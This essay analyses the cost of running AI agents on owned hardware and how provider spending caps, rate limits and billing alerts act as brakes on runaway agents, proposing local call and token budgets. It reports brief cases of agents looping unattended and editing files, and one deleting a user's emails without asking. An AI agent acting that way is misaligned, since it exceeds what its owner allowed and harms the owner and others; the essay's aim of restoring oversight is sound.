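A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a machine's power by its writing speed gives the joules it uses per token. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600,000 joules. The electricity for a million output tokens therefore costs

(W / s) × (1,000,000 / 3,600,000) × p

where W is the power in watts, s is the speed in tokens per second, and p is the price of a kilowatt-hour. The average US household paid 18.16 cents in August, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), which the US government's energy statistics agency publishes. The home server draws about 500 watts and writes up to 286 tokens a second for a single request. That is 1.7 joules a token, or 0.49 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, which costs 9 cents.

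The table adds three other machines. Hessling's *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis* measured the speed of a single RTX 5090, and Zhang and colleagues measured the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop with unified memory. The power figures for these two are the maximums for the card or chip alone, as listed in Yang and Armour's *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The Mac mini's figures come from *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026), which used a typical power draw instead of a meter reading.

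| Machine and model | Watts | Tokens per second | Joules per token | Electricity per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two RTX 5090s, Qwen3.8-27B | 500 | 286 | 1.7 | $0.09 |
| One RTX 5090, Qwen3.6-27B | 575 | 52 | 11 | $0.56 |
| DGX Spark, Gemma 4 E4B | 140 | 17 | 8.1 | $0.41 |
| Mac mini M2 Pro, Bielik 11B | 40 | 15 | 2.7 | $0.13 |

The 500 watts in the first row looks low for a machine whose two cards can draw 575 watts each, but doubling it would add only 9 cents. The machine is also faster because it uses a more compressed model and a second, smaller model that drafts tokens for the main one to check. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) measured 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters on a cheaper card, the RTX 4060 Ti. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model used about 2.4 joules a token, or 12 cents of electricity per million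 tokens, counting only the card.

Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens on Opus 5.5, but only 50 cents on Haiku 5.5, which is slightly less than the electricity for a single RTX 5090 at full power. Providers can charge so little partly because their servers process requests in batches, loading the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch. Yang and Armour found that a server with eight data-centre cards used 6.6 times as much energy per token, on average, when it handled one request at a time as when it was kept full. A home machine running a lone agent also handles one request at a time, so it misses this saving.

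Unified-memory machines draw less power, but how much energy they save depends on the load. In *Silicon Showdown*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) got up to 23 times as many tokens per joule from an Apple M3 Ultra as from an RTX 5090 with a very small model. Yang and Armour compared a fully loaded DGX Spark with an RTX PRO 6000 and found almost no difference once they counted the Spark's whole chip package, including its memory. A single looping agent is closer to the *Silicon Showdown* test than to a full load.

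### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only writing, but agents mostly read. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) uses two rates instead:

energy = a × input tokens + b × output tokens

The rate for input, a, stays the same however many requests the server handles at once, while b falls as that number rises. The equation predicted the measured energy use of two older models on a data-centre card to within about 10 percent on average. The example loop reads 100 tokens for each one it writes, so even a small a adds up.

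In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on a server with two RTX PRO 6000 cards, gave it 50 programming tasks one after another, and recorded the power of the whole machine. The machine used 58.4 joules per output token, about twice the 29.8 joules it used on mathematics problems. On the programming tasks, the agent had to read a growing history and wait while its tools ran. At the household price, electricity for these tasks cost $2.95 per million output tokens, or about 15 cents per task.

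The graphics cards drew only 56 percent of the power, so measuring them alone would have missed the rest. Energy per step also tended to rise during a task. The machine's power hardly changed, but later steps took longer, probably because the agent had more history to read.

### The example loop at home

The most electricity an agent stuck in a loop all day can use is the machine's maximum power multiplied by the time. A desktop that draws 300 watts continuously uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $1.31, or $39 over thirty days. The 300 watts is an assumption, but it lies between the DGX Spark's limit of 140 watts (61 cents a day) and the home server's 500 watts ($2.18 a day). Even the server that Luo and colleagues tested, at 1,406 watts, would cost $6.13 a day to run.

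Location affects the electricity cost less than the choice of machine does. In the contiguous United States, EIA's average prices for all customers range from 8.91 cents per kilowatt-hour in North Dakota to 29.02 cents in California. At those prices, the 300-watt machine would cost between 64 cents and $2.09 a day to run.

The hosted loop costs $302 a day on Opus 5.5 without caching, about 230 times the $1.31, but Opus is a much larger model than the local one. On Haiku 5.5 it costs $7.56 a day, less than six times the $1.31. If the owner also counts $4.80 a day for wear, the home server costs about $7 a day, and its advantage over Haiku almost disappears. But the owner doesn't pay for wear with each call or see it on a bill.

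The real electricity cost may be lower still, since a machine rarely runs at full power all day. The home server spent about 3.8 hours a day writing. A third of that workload would take a little over an hour of writing a day and cost 11 cents. That figure excludes the electricity used for reading and while idle, though the owner would pay for the idle power anyway if the machine is always on.

Not every machine can keep up with the loop, which sends 72 million input tokens a day, or 833 a second. Zhang and colleagues timed an M4 Pro Mac mini with 64 gigabytes of memory running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model in Hugging Face's guide. It read 16,384 tokens in 19 to 25 seconds, depending on the program, or 655 to 870 tokens a second. At those speeds, reading the loop's 50,000 tokens would take about 57 to 76 seconds. Writing the 500 output tokens would take another 9 to 14 seconds, so the Mac mini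 would make a call every 66 to 90 seconds instead of every minute. The true interval is probably longer, since reading slows down as prompts grow.

Local servers can also reuse text they have already processed, as providers do with prompt caching. If the Mac mini reused 45,000 of the 50,000 tokens, each call would take only 15 to 22 seconds. The home server reused 182 million of its 224 million input tokens. A harness that drops the oldest messages before every call changes the start of the prompt, which may force the server to read nearly everything again. When a heartbeat resends an unchanged history, the server can reuse almost all of it, so the hardware, like Anthropic's rate limit on input, limits the most repetitive loops least.

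### The limits that hardware imposes

The machine's speed acts like a strict rate limit. The Mac mini can read about 39,000 to 52,000 new tokens a minute, while Anthropic's Start tier allows 2 million on Opus 5.5. Some combinations of machine and model are slower. On the M5 Pro machine, Qwen3.8-27B needs about 52 seconds just to write the loop's 500 output tokens.

A busy local server normally makes requests wait instead of refusing them, so the harness receives no HTTP 429 and doesn't start counting retries. The agent continues more slowly, and the owner gets no error message that might lead them to investigate.

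Hardware does more to restrain agents that multiply. The home server wrote 962 tokens a second for eight simultaneous requests, compared with 268 for one (including the time to read the prompt), so each of the eight ran at about half the normal speed. As more agents join, each gets a smaller share, and their total output can't exceed what the machine can produce. The machine's maximum power draw also limits how fast the electricity bill can grow, whereas the owner of a hosted fleet pays for every extra call.

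Too many requests at once may also crash the server. When Zhang and colleagues tested a very small model on the M5 Pro, one program crashed at 16 simultaneous requests, and another completed only 2 of 100 agent requests at the same load. After a crash, the agents can't call the model until the server restarts.

Memory limits how long an agent's history can be. Hessling found that a single RTX 5090 had room for Qwen3.6-27B and a context of about 131,000 tokens. Without compaction, a run like the 500-step one described earlier would fill that context after about 120 steps, compared with about 990 on Opus 5.5.

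Servers differ in how they handle prompts that are too long. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one program with its default settings rejected them, but two others, llama.cpp and Ollama, silently shortened them. A rejection may stop the agent, but if the prompt is shortened, the agent continues without part of its history. If the missing part contains its task or a record of what it has already tried, the agent could get stuck in a loop.

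Running out of memory can also slow a machine drastically without stopping it. Zhang and colleagues sent three prompts, the longest of 30,000 tokens, to two Macs. The Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory took 2.5 times as long to handle them together as one by one, and no error appeared. The 64-gigabyte Mac did not have this problem. Javat and Kazakov found that when a model was too large for a graphics card's memory, moving part of it to the computer's ordinary memory cut its speed by more than 90 percent.

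Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and processors slow down when they get too hot. Javat and Kazakov found that a fan-cooled Mac sustained higher speeds than a fanless one. An owner can also lower a card's power limit, but this is a poor way to slow an agent. On the server Luo and colleagues used, a limit of 400 watts per card didn't slow the reasoning test. At 300 watts, the speed fell to about a third, and each token took 2.5 times as much energy as at 400.

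An accidental hardware failure could also stop a runaway agent, but perhaps only after months. The post about the home server cites forum reports of RTX PRO 6000 cards that reset themselves after months of continuous use and worked again only after someone cut the power.

None of these limits adds up an agent's use over time, so local hardware has no equivalent of a monthly spending cap. Even if Anthropic's $500 monthly cap applied to the electricity, the 300-watt machine would never reach it, because spending $500 would take more than a year and the count resets each month.

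### Open weights and owned hardware

An open-weight model doesn't have to run at home, and the brake disappears only when it does. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the owner pays for | Cost of the example loop per day | Who can cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its provider | Tokens | $302 on Opus 5.5, without caching | The provider |
| Open model through a hosting company | Tokens | Varies by model and company | The hosting company |
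| Open model on a rented GPU | Hours | $12 to $24 for an RTX 5090, looping or idle | The rental company |
| Open model on owned hardware | Electricity | About $1.31 at 300 watts | No outside company |

A hosting company can refuse requests just as Anthropic can. In *The Container That Forgot to Stop*, an agent using an open-weight model lost access when its subscription expired.

A rented graphics card costs the same per hour whatever the agent does. In May 2026, several companies rented out an RTX 5090 for $0.51 to $0.99 an hour, according to *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency*. The company Lambda charged $3.29 to $4.29 an hour, or $79 to $103 a day, for one of Nvidia's H100 data-centre cards. A looping agent adds nothing to these charges, so the renter can't detect the loop from the bill. But the bill does give the renter a reason to shut down a machine they no longer need,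 and the rental company can take the machine back if the payments stop.

The post estimates that buying hardware becomes cheaper than renting it once the machine is busy for 26 to 45 percent of the month. A loop that ran all month would pass that threshold, so someone who looked only at how busy the machine was might conclude that buying it had been a good decision.

Owners can also combine local and hosted models. In the post's setup, the "upstream" model, from DeepSeek, runs on another company's servers. If that model directs the agents, the company could still interrupt them by refusing requests to the model, even though the Qwen model at home would keep working.

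### How capable are the models that fit at home?

Models that fit on a home machine can now use tools and write code, but there is little evidence on how well they work as agents over long runs. In August 2025 Epoch AI, an organization that tracks progress in AI, estimated that a single RTX 5090 graphics card could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is now more than a year old.

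More recent comparisons mostly cover open models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, which would make it seven or eight months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as closed models.

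Few people can run models of that class at home. Yang and Armour needed a server with eight H100 cards for GLM-5.3-Flash, whose parameters alone take up 306 gigabytes. The model is too large for any ordinary graphics card, but a wealthy enthusiast could fit it on a desktop with unified memory, since such machines come with up to 512 gigabytes.

Yang and Armour also tested models small enough for a single card on seven benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, science, programming and tool use. Gemma 4 26B, which fits on a 96-gigabyte card, averaged 79.5 out of 100. The benchmarks consist mostly of short problems with definite answers, so a good score doesn't show that a model will stay on task for hundreds of steps. Luo and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as a coding agent, but they measured its energy use, not its success. The home-server post rates the same model as highly as the larger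 DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the rating isn't independent because the post credits Qwen3.8-27B with its research. The server's logs are better evidence that such a model can at least keep agents busy, since it handled 224 million tokens in a day.

The benchmarks did reveal a weakness relevant to runaways, since models were more likely to reach the limit on response length when they reasoned before answering. Yang and Armour capped each response at between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the test. Models hit the cap in 17 percent of requests with reasoning turned on, compared with 3 percent with it off. Four Qwen configurations with reasoning on hit it in 25 to 62 percent. Some of those responses would have ended soon afterwards, but on a local server with no cap, a single call can continue until it fills the context window.

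## What is lost when one more step costs almost nothing?

Buying model calls from a provider protects the owner of a runaway agent in five ways. The budget caps the number of steps. An unexpected bill or a refused request warns the owner. The price of each call gives the owner a reason to design short loops. The provider can see the agent's requests, and it can stop answering them while the owner is asleep. Local inference removes some of these protections and weakens others.

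### The five protections

Running a model locally removes the limit on an agent's total steps, because electricity is so cheap that no ordinary budget would run out. The machine's speed still limits how many steps the agent can take in a day.

The owner loses much of the warning that an unexpected bill provides. Suzuki Shoten's *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong* describes an OpenClaw agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that started working by itself at 2:47 one morning in March 2026. Its heartbeat file contained no instructions, but another file instructed it to look for tasks proactively. A third instructed it to check the size of its history after every response and archive the history if it grew too long. Each check made the history longer. By 5:24 the agent had made 19 tool calls, some of which edited files, and had spent $1.29. That is a small sum, but the owner had expected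 to pay about 3 cents a day. A 300-watt machine at home would have used at most 14 cents of electricity in that time, too little to notice on a household bill.

Shopify automatically cuts off an employee's access to AI tools if their spending spikes within a day, its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, said in *The Pulse*. The employee can restore access if the spike was deliberate. Thawar said this had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's infrastructure. He gave no numbers and was describing his own company's system, but this is the most direct testimony that monitoring spending catches runaway agents.

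Running models locally also removes the warning that refused requests provide. Rate-limit errors alerted Shifu to a wasteful health check, but a busy local server would have queued those requests instead. The owner of a local machine may notice a noisy fan or slow responses, but only if they are in the room or trying to use it.

Developers also have less incentive to design short loops. rezhajul calculates that an agent using 2,000 tokens per heartbeat check uses 192,000 tokens a day if it wakes every 15 minutes and 48,000 if it wakes every hour. rezhajul recommends waking agents at most once an hour and having them read fewer files at each check. Both changes save money, but they also give an agent fewer chances to go wrong. On a slow local machine, developers still have a reason to keep prompts short, but hardly any reason to limit how many steps an agent takes overnight.

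No outside company sees the requests sent to a local model. OpenHands' *What Is a Local LLM?* lists this as a difference from hosted models, and many owners switch for this reason. Losing that outside view currently makes little difference to stopping runaway agents, since none of the providers discussed earlier is known to check customers' agents for useless repetition. Websites and email services still see whatever the agent sends them.

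An outside company also can't switch off an agent that runs on a local model. A provider can suspend an account after someone else complains about it, and calls end automatically when a card or subscription expires. A forgotten agent on a local machine continues until it finishes, the machine fails or someone stops it.

Advice to owners often relies on the provider. To guard against runaway costs, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, recommend buying prepaid credit, checking the provider's usage page every week, turning on billing alerts, and manually ending any task that takes far too long. Only the last of these works on a local machine, and it requires someone to be watching.

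### How many more steps a local agent takes

Suppose an agent takes r steps a day and the owner notices and stops it after T days. Left alone, it takes rT steps. If each step costs c and the provider refuses requests once spending reaches a budget B, the agent can take at most B/c steps. Whichever number is smaller determines how long it runs. If each step does harm h, the total is

h · min(B/c, rT)

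The example loop takes 1,440 steps a day and costs $0.21 a step on Opus 5.5 without caching. A $500 cap therefore stops the hosted agent after about 2,380 steps (B/c), late on the second day. If the owner goes away for a week, the local agent takes 10,080 steps (rT). If each step sends an unwanted email, the local agent sends about 7,700 more than the hosted one.

On the 300-watt machine, $500 of electricity would last about 380 days, or some 550,000 steps. No realistic absence would last that long, so how long a runaway agent keeps going would depend only on how soon the owner notices it.

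The cap reduces harm only if the owner takes longer to notice than the agent takes to spend the budget, or

T > B/(rc)

For the uncached loop this is 1.7 days, so an owner who checks on the agent every day loses nothing by running the model locally. The loop never reaches a monthly cap of $200,000, so under that cap the owner loses nothing however long they are away.

With caching, a step costs $0.039 and the $500 cap allows about 12,800 steps, enough for the hosted agent to run for the whole week away, as the local one does. Without caching, the gap between them widens with a longer absence. Over thirty days, the local agent takes 43,200 steps and the hosted agent takes 2,380, unless a monthly reset lets the hosted agent resume.

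The formula assumes that every step does the same harm. If the first step does all the damage, the cap makes no difference. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asks OpenClaw to organize old emails. The agent decides that many have expired and deletes them without asking. They give no date or logs for this case, but it illustrates a mistake that can happen within a few calls.

The comparison also assumes that the owner takes equally long to notice in both cases, but billing alerts and refusals can prompt the owner of a hosted agent to check on it sooner. Suppose both agents take one step per minute, and an alert leads the owner to stop the hosted agent after one day, while the local agent runs for the full week. The hosted agent takes 1,440 steps and the local one 10,080, however high the cap is. So customers with a $200,000 cap can still lose protection by going local if they read their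 alerts, which are worth more to them than the cap.

### Does a lower price change what owners do?

The comparison so far assumes that an agent takes the same number of steps a day whether it runs locally or through a provider. But when steps cost almost nothing, owners may wake agents more often, leave them on overnight or give them less important work.

Practical guides encourage more frequent checks when each check is free. *OpenClaw Heartbeat Explained*, by mrprompts, points out that an hourly heartbeat makes 720 calls a month just to check whether there is anything to do, and that owners who pay for those calls tend to set a long interval. It suggests sending heartbeats to a small local model and using the paid model only for real work. The heartbeat can then be "as frequent as you want, because the check costs nothing." The guide still suggests starting with an hour and using longer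 intervals for agents with little to do. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes.

More frequent checks create more opportunities for an accident like Suzuki Shoten's. Suppose, for illustration, that each check has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a runaway. The chance of at least one runaway in a month is then about 7 percent with hourly checks and 25 percent with checks every 15 minutes.

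Moving heartbeats to a local model can also make them safer. After the runaway, Suzuki Shoten gave the job to Gemma 3 4B, a small model running on the owner's hardware. It also explicitly told the agent to do nothing else, started a fresh session for every check and limited the agent to reading one file. These restrictions address the cause of the runaway, whereas the free model only lowers the bill. Suzuki Shoten also noted that OpenClaw had no built-in detection of abnormal token use and advised owners to set a monthly cap with their provider. That cap wouldn't cover the heartbeats now running on the local model.

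Some owners do run local agents for longer. njannasch uses both Claude Code and a local agent called Hermes, and writes in a post that Claude Code's sessions start and end, while Hermes "runs 24/7." The post lists Claude Code's cost as API credits and Hermes's as electricity. But Hermes does a different job, persistent automation, so price may not be why it runs longer.

A writer for Tom's Hardware processed 20 to 50 million tokens a day on a mini PC, then bought a second one and reached 50 to 80 million. The writer had already wanted to expand the project, so this shows that a committed user fills the available capacity, not that free tokens cause waste. A runaway agent could easily go unnoticed on such a setup, since the example loop reads 72 million tokens a day, about as much as the writer's entire legitimate workload.

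Employees whose company pays for their tokens are in a similar situation. Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to figures that Gergely quotes from The Information. For the 85,000 employees covered, that averages about 24 million tokens per person per day, or a third of the example loop. Engineers at the company told Gergely that many colleagues ran an agent similar to OpenClaw that used many tokens for little or no result. However, Meta had an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by token use, which gave them a reason to waste tokens that someone with a computer at home doesn't have. Amazon had one too, and Fortune (2026) relays a report that its staff ran an AI tool on trivial tasks to climb it.

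Flat subscriptions are a closer comparison, because the subscriber pays nothing extra for another step until the allowance runs out. Some of Anthropic's subscribers ran Claude around the clock until it introduced weekly limits in 2025. Even under those limits, most subscribers on its largest plan got an estimated 240 to 480 hours of the Sonnet 4 model a week, according to VentureBeat. A week has 168 hours, so one forgotten agent with typical usage could have run all week without reaching the limit. When GitHub ended flat pricing for its coding assistant, Copilot, it said that a quick question and an autonomous session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount.

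High prices don't necessarily make owners run fewer steps. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* warns that an OpenClaw assistant on an expensive model can easily cost $50 a day, and mentions people who lost $20 overnight to a misconfigured heartbeat. The writer responded by choosing a cheaper hosted model and sending simple tasks to a local one. Large companies can keep paying for a while. Axios reported in May 2026 that ServiceNow and Uber had already spent their token budgets for the year.

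### What economists have measured

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If it is above one, total spending rises as the price falls. More efficient computing can then increase the total resources used, an effect called the Jevons paradox.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated short-run price elasticities of demand just above one for language models and concluded that the Jevons paradox had limited scope. Part of the response to price comes from customers switching between sellers, so total use would respond less.

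Aubakirova and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI*, found a much weaker relationship on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Across the models they compared, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This isn't a causal estimate, because better models tend to cost more and attract users anyway. They also saw some signs of the Jevons paradox, since a few very cheap models were used in far more applications, with longer prompts and more repetitions. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42, but that figure comes from simulating a halved price, so it depends on the simulation's assumptions about how customers behave.

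These estimates can't predict what happens when an owner moves an agent to their own machine. On Opus 5.5, the example loop costs about 230 times as much as the electricity for the 300-watt machine. If the elasticity stayed the same over such a large price drop, a value of 0.06 would imply 1.4 times as much use, while a value of 1.1 would imply about 400 times as much. Hardware would prevent the 400-fold increase, and nobody has observed a price change of that size for the same agent. Aubakirova and colleagues also exclude locally hosted models from their data.

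None of these studies measures agent accidents. Cheaper steps plausibly lead to more runaways, but the evidence comes from practitioners' advice, a few individual setups and workplaces with distorted incentives.

### The case that the loss is small

In a long run, a provider's limit is far better than none, although critics can fairly say that such limits let some excess use through and that nobody designed them for safety. Zheng and colleagues call prepaid credit "a hard circuit breaker" that nobody can bypass, but OpenAI tells customers not to rely on it as an instant cut-off. Even if the $500 cap let through twice the permitted spending, the example loop would stop after about 4,760 steps, less than half the number the local agent takes in a week.

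A more serious problem is that providers' limits are not intended as safety measures. When a provider relaxes them, as Anthropic did in May 2026, an owner who relies on them may lose protection even without switching to a local model.

A local loop that only uses electricity also does almost no harm, and the same loop on a hosted model can cost hundreds of dollars. This is a strong point in favour of local inference, because the bill itself is part of the damage. In the week-long example, the hosted agent costs its owner $500 and the local one about $9. The local agent takes 7,700 more steps, so it does more damage overall only if each step causes more than about 6 cents of harm:

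(500 − 9) / 7,700 ≈ $0.064

An agent that repeatedly wakes up and finds nothing to do is below that threshold, but one that sends unwanted messages or corrupts records may be well above it. The owner pays the whole bill for a hosted loop, while other people may bear much of the harm an agent's actions cause. An owner who thinks only about cost will therefore believe local inference is safer than it is.

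Slow hardware offers some protection. Sagrista, in *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, got 35 to 40 tokens a second from a model that uses only part of its parameters for each token. A 27-billion-parameter model that uses all of them ran at about 4.5, which Sagrista considered almost unusable. At that speed, writing the 500 output tokens for each step of the loop takes 111 seconds, so the agent could take at most about 5,400 steps in a week, and fewer once reading time is included. It would take fewer steps than the uncached hosted agent only if each step took more than 4.2 minutes. Some home machines might be that slow with long prompts, but njannasch's setup writes 125 tokens a second.

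It is less clear whether weaker models make runaways less dangerous. A less capable agent may fail to complete a harmful plan, but it may also misunderstand its task more often or fail to recognize that it is stuck. Sagrista found that the faster model "tends to overthink a lot," though its results were good enough to compensate. There is no available comparison of how often local and hosted agents run away.

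The owner can always unplug the machine, which, unlike a provider's refusal, also stops any scripts the agent left running there. But someone whose agent calls a hosted model can usually do the same, since the harness runs on their machine too. In both cases they first have to notice the problem. If the machine is at home, they also have to be there to unplug it, or have set up a way to control it remotely.

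Other services keep their own limits. An email company can block an account that sends too much, and a website can refuse an agent that requests too many pages. These limits may stop the most harmful part of a run even if the model continues. But they don't protect the owner's own files, and a paid service may let the agent continue. In the DN42 case, Amazon charged for the servers until the owner intervened.

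Users of local models also benefit because no provider refuses their requests. CODE Magazine's *Why Local LLMs Matter* cites a finding by the monitoring company Datadog that exceeded rate limits caused 60 percent of errors in calls to language models. A useful agent running locally wouldn't hit those limits and stop halfway through an edit. A fair comparison has to weigh that benefit against longer runaways, but nobody has measured how often each occurs.

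### What the owner would otherwise have run

Researchers debating whether companies should publish model weights often ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. They have mostly applied this test to deliberate misuse. It also works for accidents if we compare the risk with that of the setup the same owner would otherwise have chosen.

For many owners, the alternative to running a model locally is now a cheap hosted open model. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, a user says that continuing with OpenClaw would have cost $25 to $50 a day after Anthropic stopped covering it under subscriptions. The user moved to an open model run by a hosting company, at about a twentieth of the cost, and was still considering local hardware. If the example loop also cost a twentieth of its Opus price, a $500 cap would allow 47,600 steps.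 At one step a minute, the loop would take 33 days to reach that cap, so a monthly cap would never stop it.

The table uses that price for the hosted open model. In every case, the owner is away for a week and gets no alert, and the machine can take one step a minute.

| What the owner would otherwise run | Steps during the week | Extra steps on owned hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 without caching, $500 cap | 2,380 | 7,700 |
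| Opus 5.5 with caching, $500 cap | 10,080 | 0 |
| Hosted open model, $500 cap | 10,080 | 0 |
| Hosted open model, $10 prepaid, no automatic top-up | 952 | 9,128 |
| Open model on a rented GPU | 10,080 | 0 |
| No agent while away | 0 | 10,080 |

How long a spending limit lets an agent run depends mostly on the size of the budget and the price of a step, not on who owns the hardware. Someone who switches from Opus to a cheap hosted model and keeps the same $500 cap has already lost the cap's protection, so running a model locally afterwards removes no more of it. A small prepaid balance can still stop a loop when prices are low. Hugging Face gives Pro subscribers $2 of free credit a month for hosted models, which would pay for about 190 steps at the assumed price. If the subscriber buys no more, the loop stops after just over three hours.

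The setups in the rows with zero extra steps still differ in how an outside company can intervene. The hosting company can respond to a complaint or suspend the account, and its bill records the unusual activity. A company that rents out a graphics card sees less of what the agent is doing, but it can take the machine back if payments stop. If the operator owns the hardware, no outside company can intervene in these ways.

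The last row is the hardest to assess. An owner may leave an agent running only because it costs nothing extra, when they would have switched off or never set up one they paid for by the call. In that case, local inference adds the agent's entire risk of running away, along with any useful work it does. Estimating how common this is would require records of what the same people ran, and for how long, before and after they stopped paying for each step. Surveys of why people run local agents wouldn't be enough.

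## Can the owner of a self-hosted agent rebuild the brake?

An owner can rebuild most of the brake with a program that counts what the agent uses and blocks calls past a threshold. A provider's spending cap is effective because the provider applies it to almost every account by default, keeps it on a server the agent can't change, and counts something that grows with every call. A local program can count just as well, and with some work the owner can put it out of the agent's reach, but it isn't on by default, so the owner has to think of switching it on.

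### What to count when a call costs nothing

Software that caps spending usually multiplies the tokens in each call by a price from its settings and adds up the results. An owner who runs a local model may well enter a price of zero, and the total then stays at zero however long the agent runs. Microsoft's TokenOps caps a run's total cost and checks the cost of the next call, but neither would stop an agent at a price of zero. Its limits on the number of calls, repeated actions and simultaneous calls would still work, because they don't depend on prices.

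The owner can count tokens, calls, running time or energy instead. A gateway, which is a program that every request to the model passes through, could also charge the local model's tokens at Opus 5.5's prices against an imaginary balance, so that tools that only accept a dollar limit work normally. This is a token budget in which an output token counts five times as much as an input token.

The table shows when different limits would stop the example loop on a 300-watt machine that keeps up with one call a minute.

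| Limit | When the example loop stops | What can get past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 at a price of zero | Never | Everything |
| $20 at Opus 5.5's prices | After 95 calls | Harmful actions that use few tokens |
| 5 million tokens | After 99 calls | Harmful actions that use few tokens |
| 100 calls | After 100 calls | A few very long calls |
| 2 hours of running time | After 120 calls | Many agents working at once |
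| 1 kilowatt-hour | After 200 calls | Slow loops on an efficient machine |

A cap on calls is the most direct way to limit what an agent does. In the harm formula, a budget allows B/c steps, which has no upper limit when a step costs nothing. Replacing B/c with a cap of N calls limits the total harm to at most h · min(N, rT). An agent that sends one unwanted email per call can send 100 under a 100-call cap, compared with about 2,380 under Anthropic's $500 cap.

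A limit on running time also ends a run that is stuck on a hanging call, when the token and call counts have stopped rising. Energy is harder to use as a limit, because the machine also draws power for other work and while idle. But a smart plug that cuts the power after a set amount of energy has the advantage of being physically separate from the machine. The sudden power cut can damage files.

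The "contract" in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives an agent separate budgets, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and 10 iterations, plus a maximum duration. The run ends as soon as the agent uses up any one of these.

The paper tested this on 70 programming problems. One set of agents was limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while the other had unlimited tokens and six rounds. The limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The reported variance is so small that no limited run can have reached 50,000 tokens, so the savings must have come from the shorter runs and from prompts that showed the agents their remaining budget. The limited agents solved 37 problems and the others solved 42, a difference that could be due to chance.

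### Reserving the cost before each call

A program that checks the total only after each call lets the last call exceed the budget. To prevent this, the gateway can reserve the cost in advance:

1. It estimates the most the next call could use, by adding the length of the prompt to the maximum length of the response.
2. It adds this estimate to the tokens already used and those reserved for calls in progress, and refuses the call if the sum exceeds the budget.
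3. Otherwise, it reserves the estimated amount and sends the call to the model.
4. When the response arrives, it records the actual use and releases the rest of the reservation.

If no call uses more than its reservation, the total can't exceed the budget. Suppose the example loop has a budget of 1 million tokens and the gateway limits each response to 4,000 tokens. The gateway reserves 54,000 tokens for each call, which then uses 50,500. After 19 calls the loop has used 959,500 tokens, and reserving another 54,000 would exceed the budget, so the gateway refuses the twentieth call. A program that checks the total only after each call would allow the twentieth and end at 1,010,000 tokens, 1 percent over the budget.

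The overrun is larger when one call uses much of the budget. Khan tested this with an agent that kept retrying a task on a budget of 2 cents. Five existing controls let it overspend in all 30 of their runs. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and two added up the cost after each call. Khan's own program, Token Budgets, reserved the cost before each call and never overspent. Khan had set the model to minimum randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation for each control. In another 160 runs, most with more randomness, Token Budgets again never overspent.

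A budget of 2 cents exaggerates the difference. With a $20 budget and calls that cost 21 cents each, checking after each call would allow overspending of about 1 percent at most, which hardly matters for a single agent.

Reserving can also leave part of the budget unspent, because a safe estimate has to be high. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. In a trial with a 5-cent budget, the program completed 22 of 40 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the rest, although the remaining money would have paid for about five more.

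A local gateway should be able to estimate more closely, because the owner has the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and can set the maximum response length on the server. Khan warns that some hosted reasoning models produce hidden text that doesn't count toward the response limit but is still billed. On a local server, the owner's software generates that text and can count it.

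Every method fails if the reported use is too low. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the actual cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their budget. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138 percent. A local server that left the token count out of some responses would cause the same problem.

Ye and Tan acknowledge that their system can't prevent a single expensive call, because the token count becomes available only when the call ends. In one test, it halted an agent with a 40,000-token budget after the agent had used 56,000. They say real-time enforcement would require providers to let customers interrupt a response and reserve tokens with a guaranteed limit. An owner who controls the model server could in principle do both.

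### Several agents on one budget

When several agents share a budget, a counter can fail even if its arithmetic is correct. In another of Khan's tests, three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call cost 23. All three checked the budget before any had recorded a cost, so each found enough units and went ahead. Together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs.

Three other designs never overspent. Two of them, written in different programming languages, let only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve 31 units, Khan's estimate for a call. The budget had room for only one reservation, so two of the three agents had to stop. The third design divided the budget among the agents in advance. With a budget of 60 units, each agent got 20, less than the estimate, so the program refused every call. With 100 units, each agent got 33, and all three calls went through, using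 69 units in total.

Khan wrote the divided version in Rust, a language whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or spends it twice, so a programmer can't forget the safeguard. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did as well as the full system.

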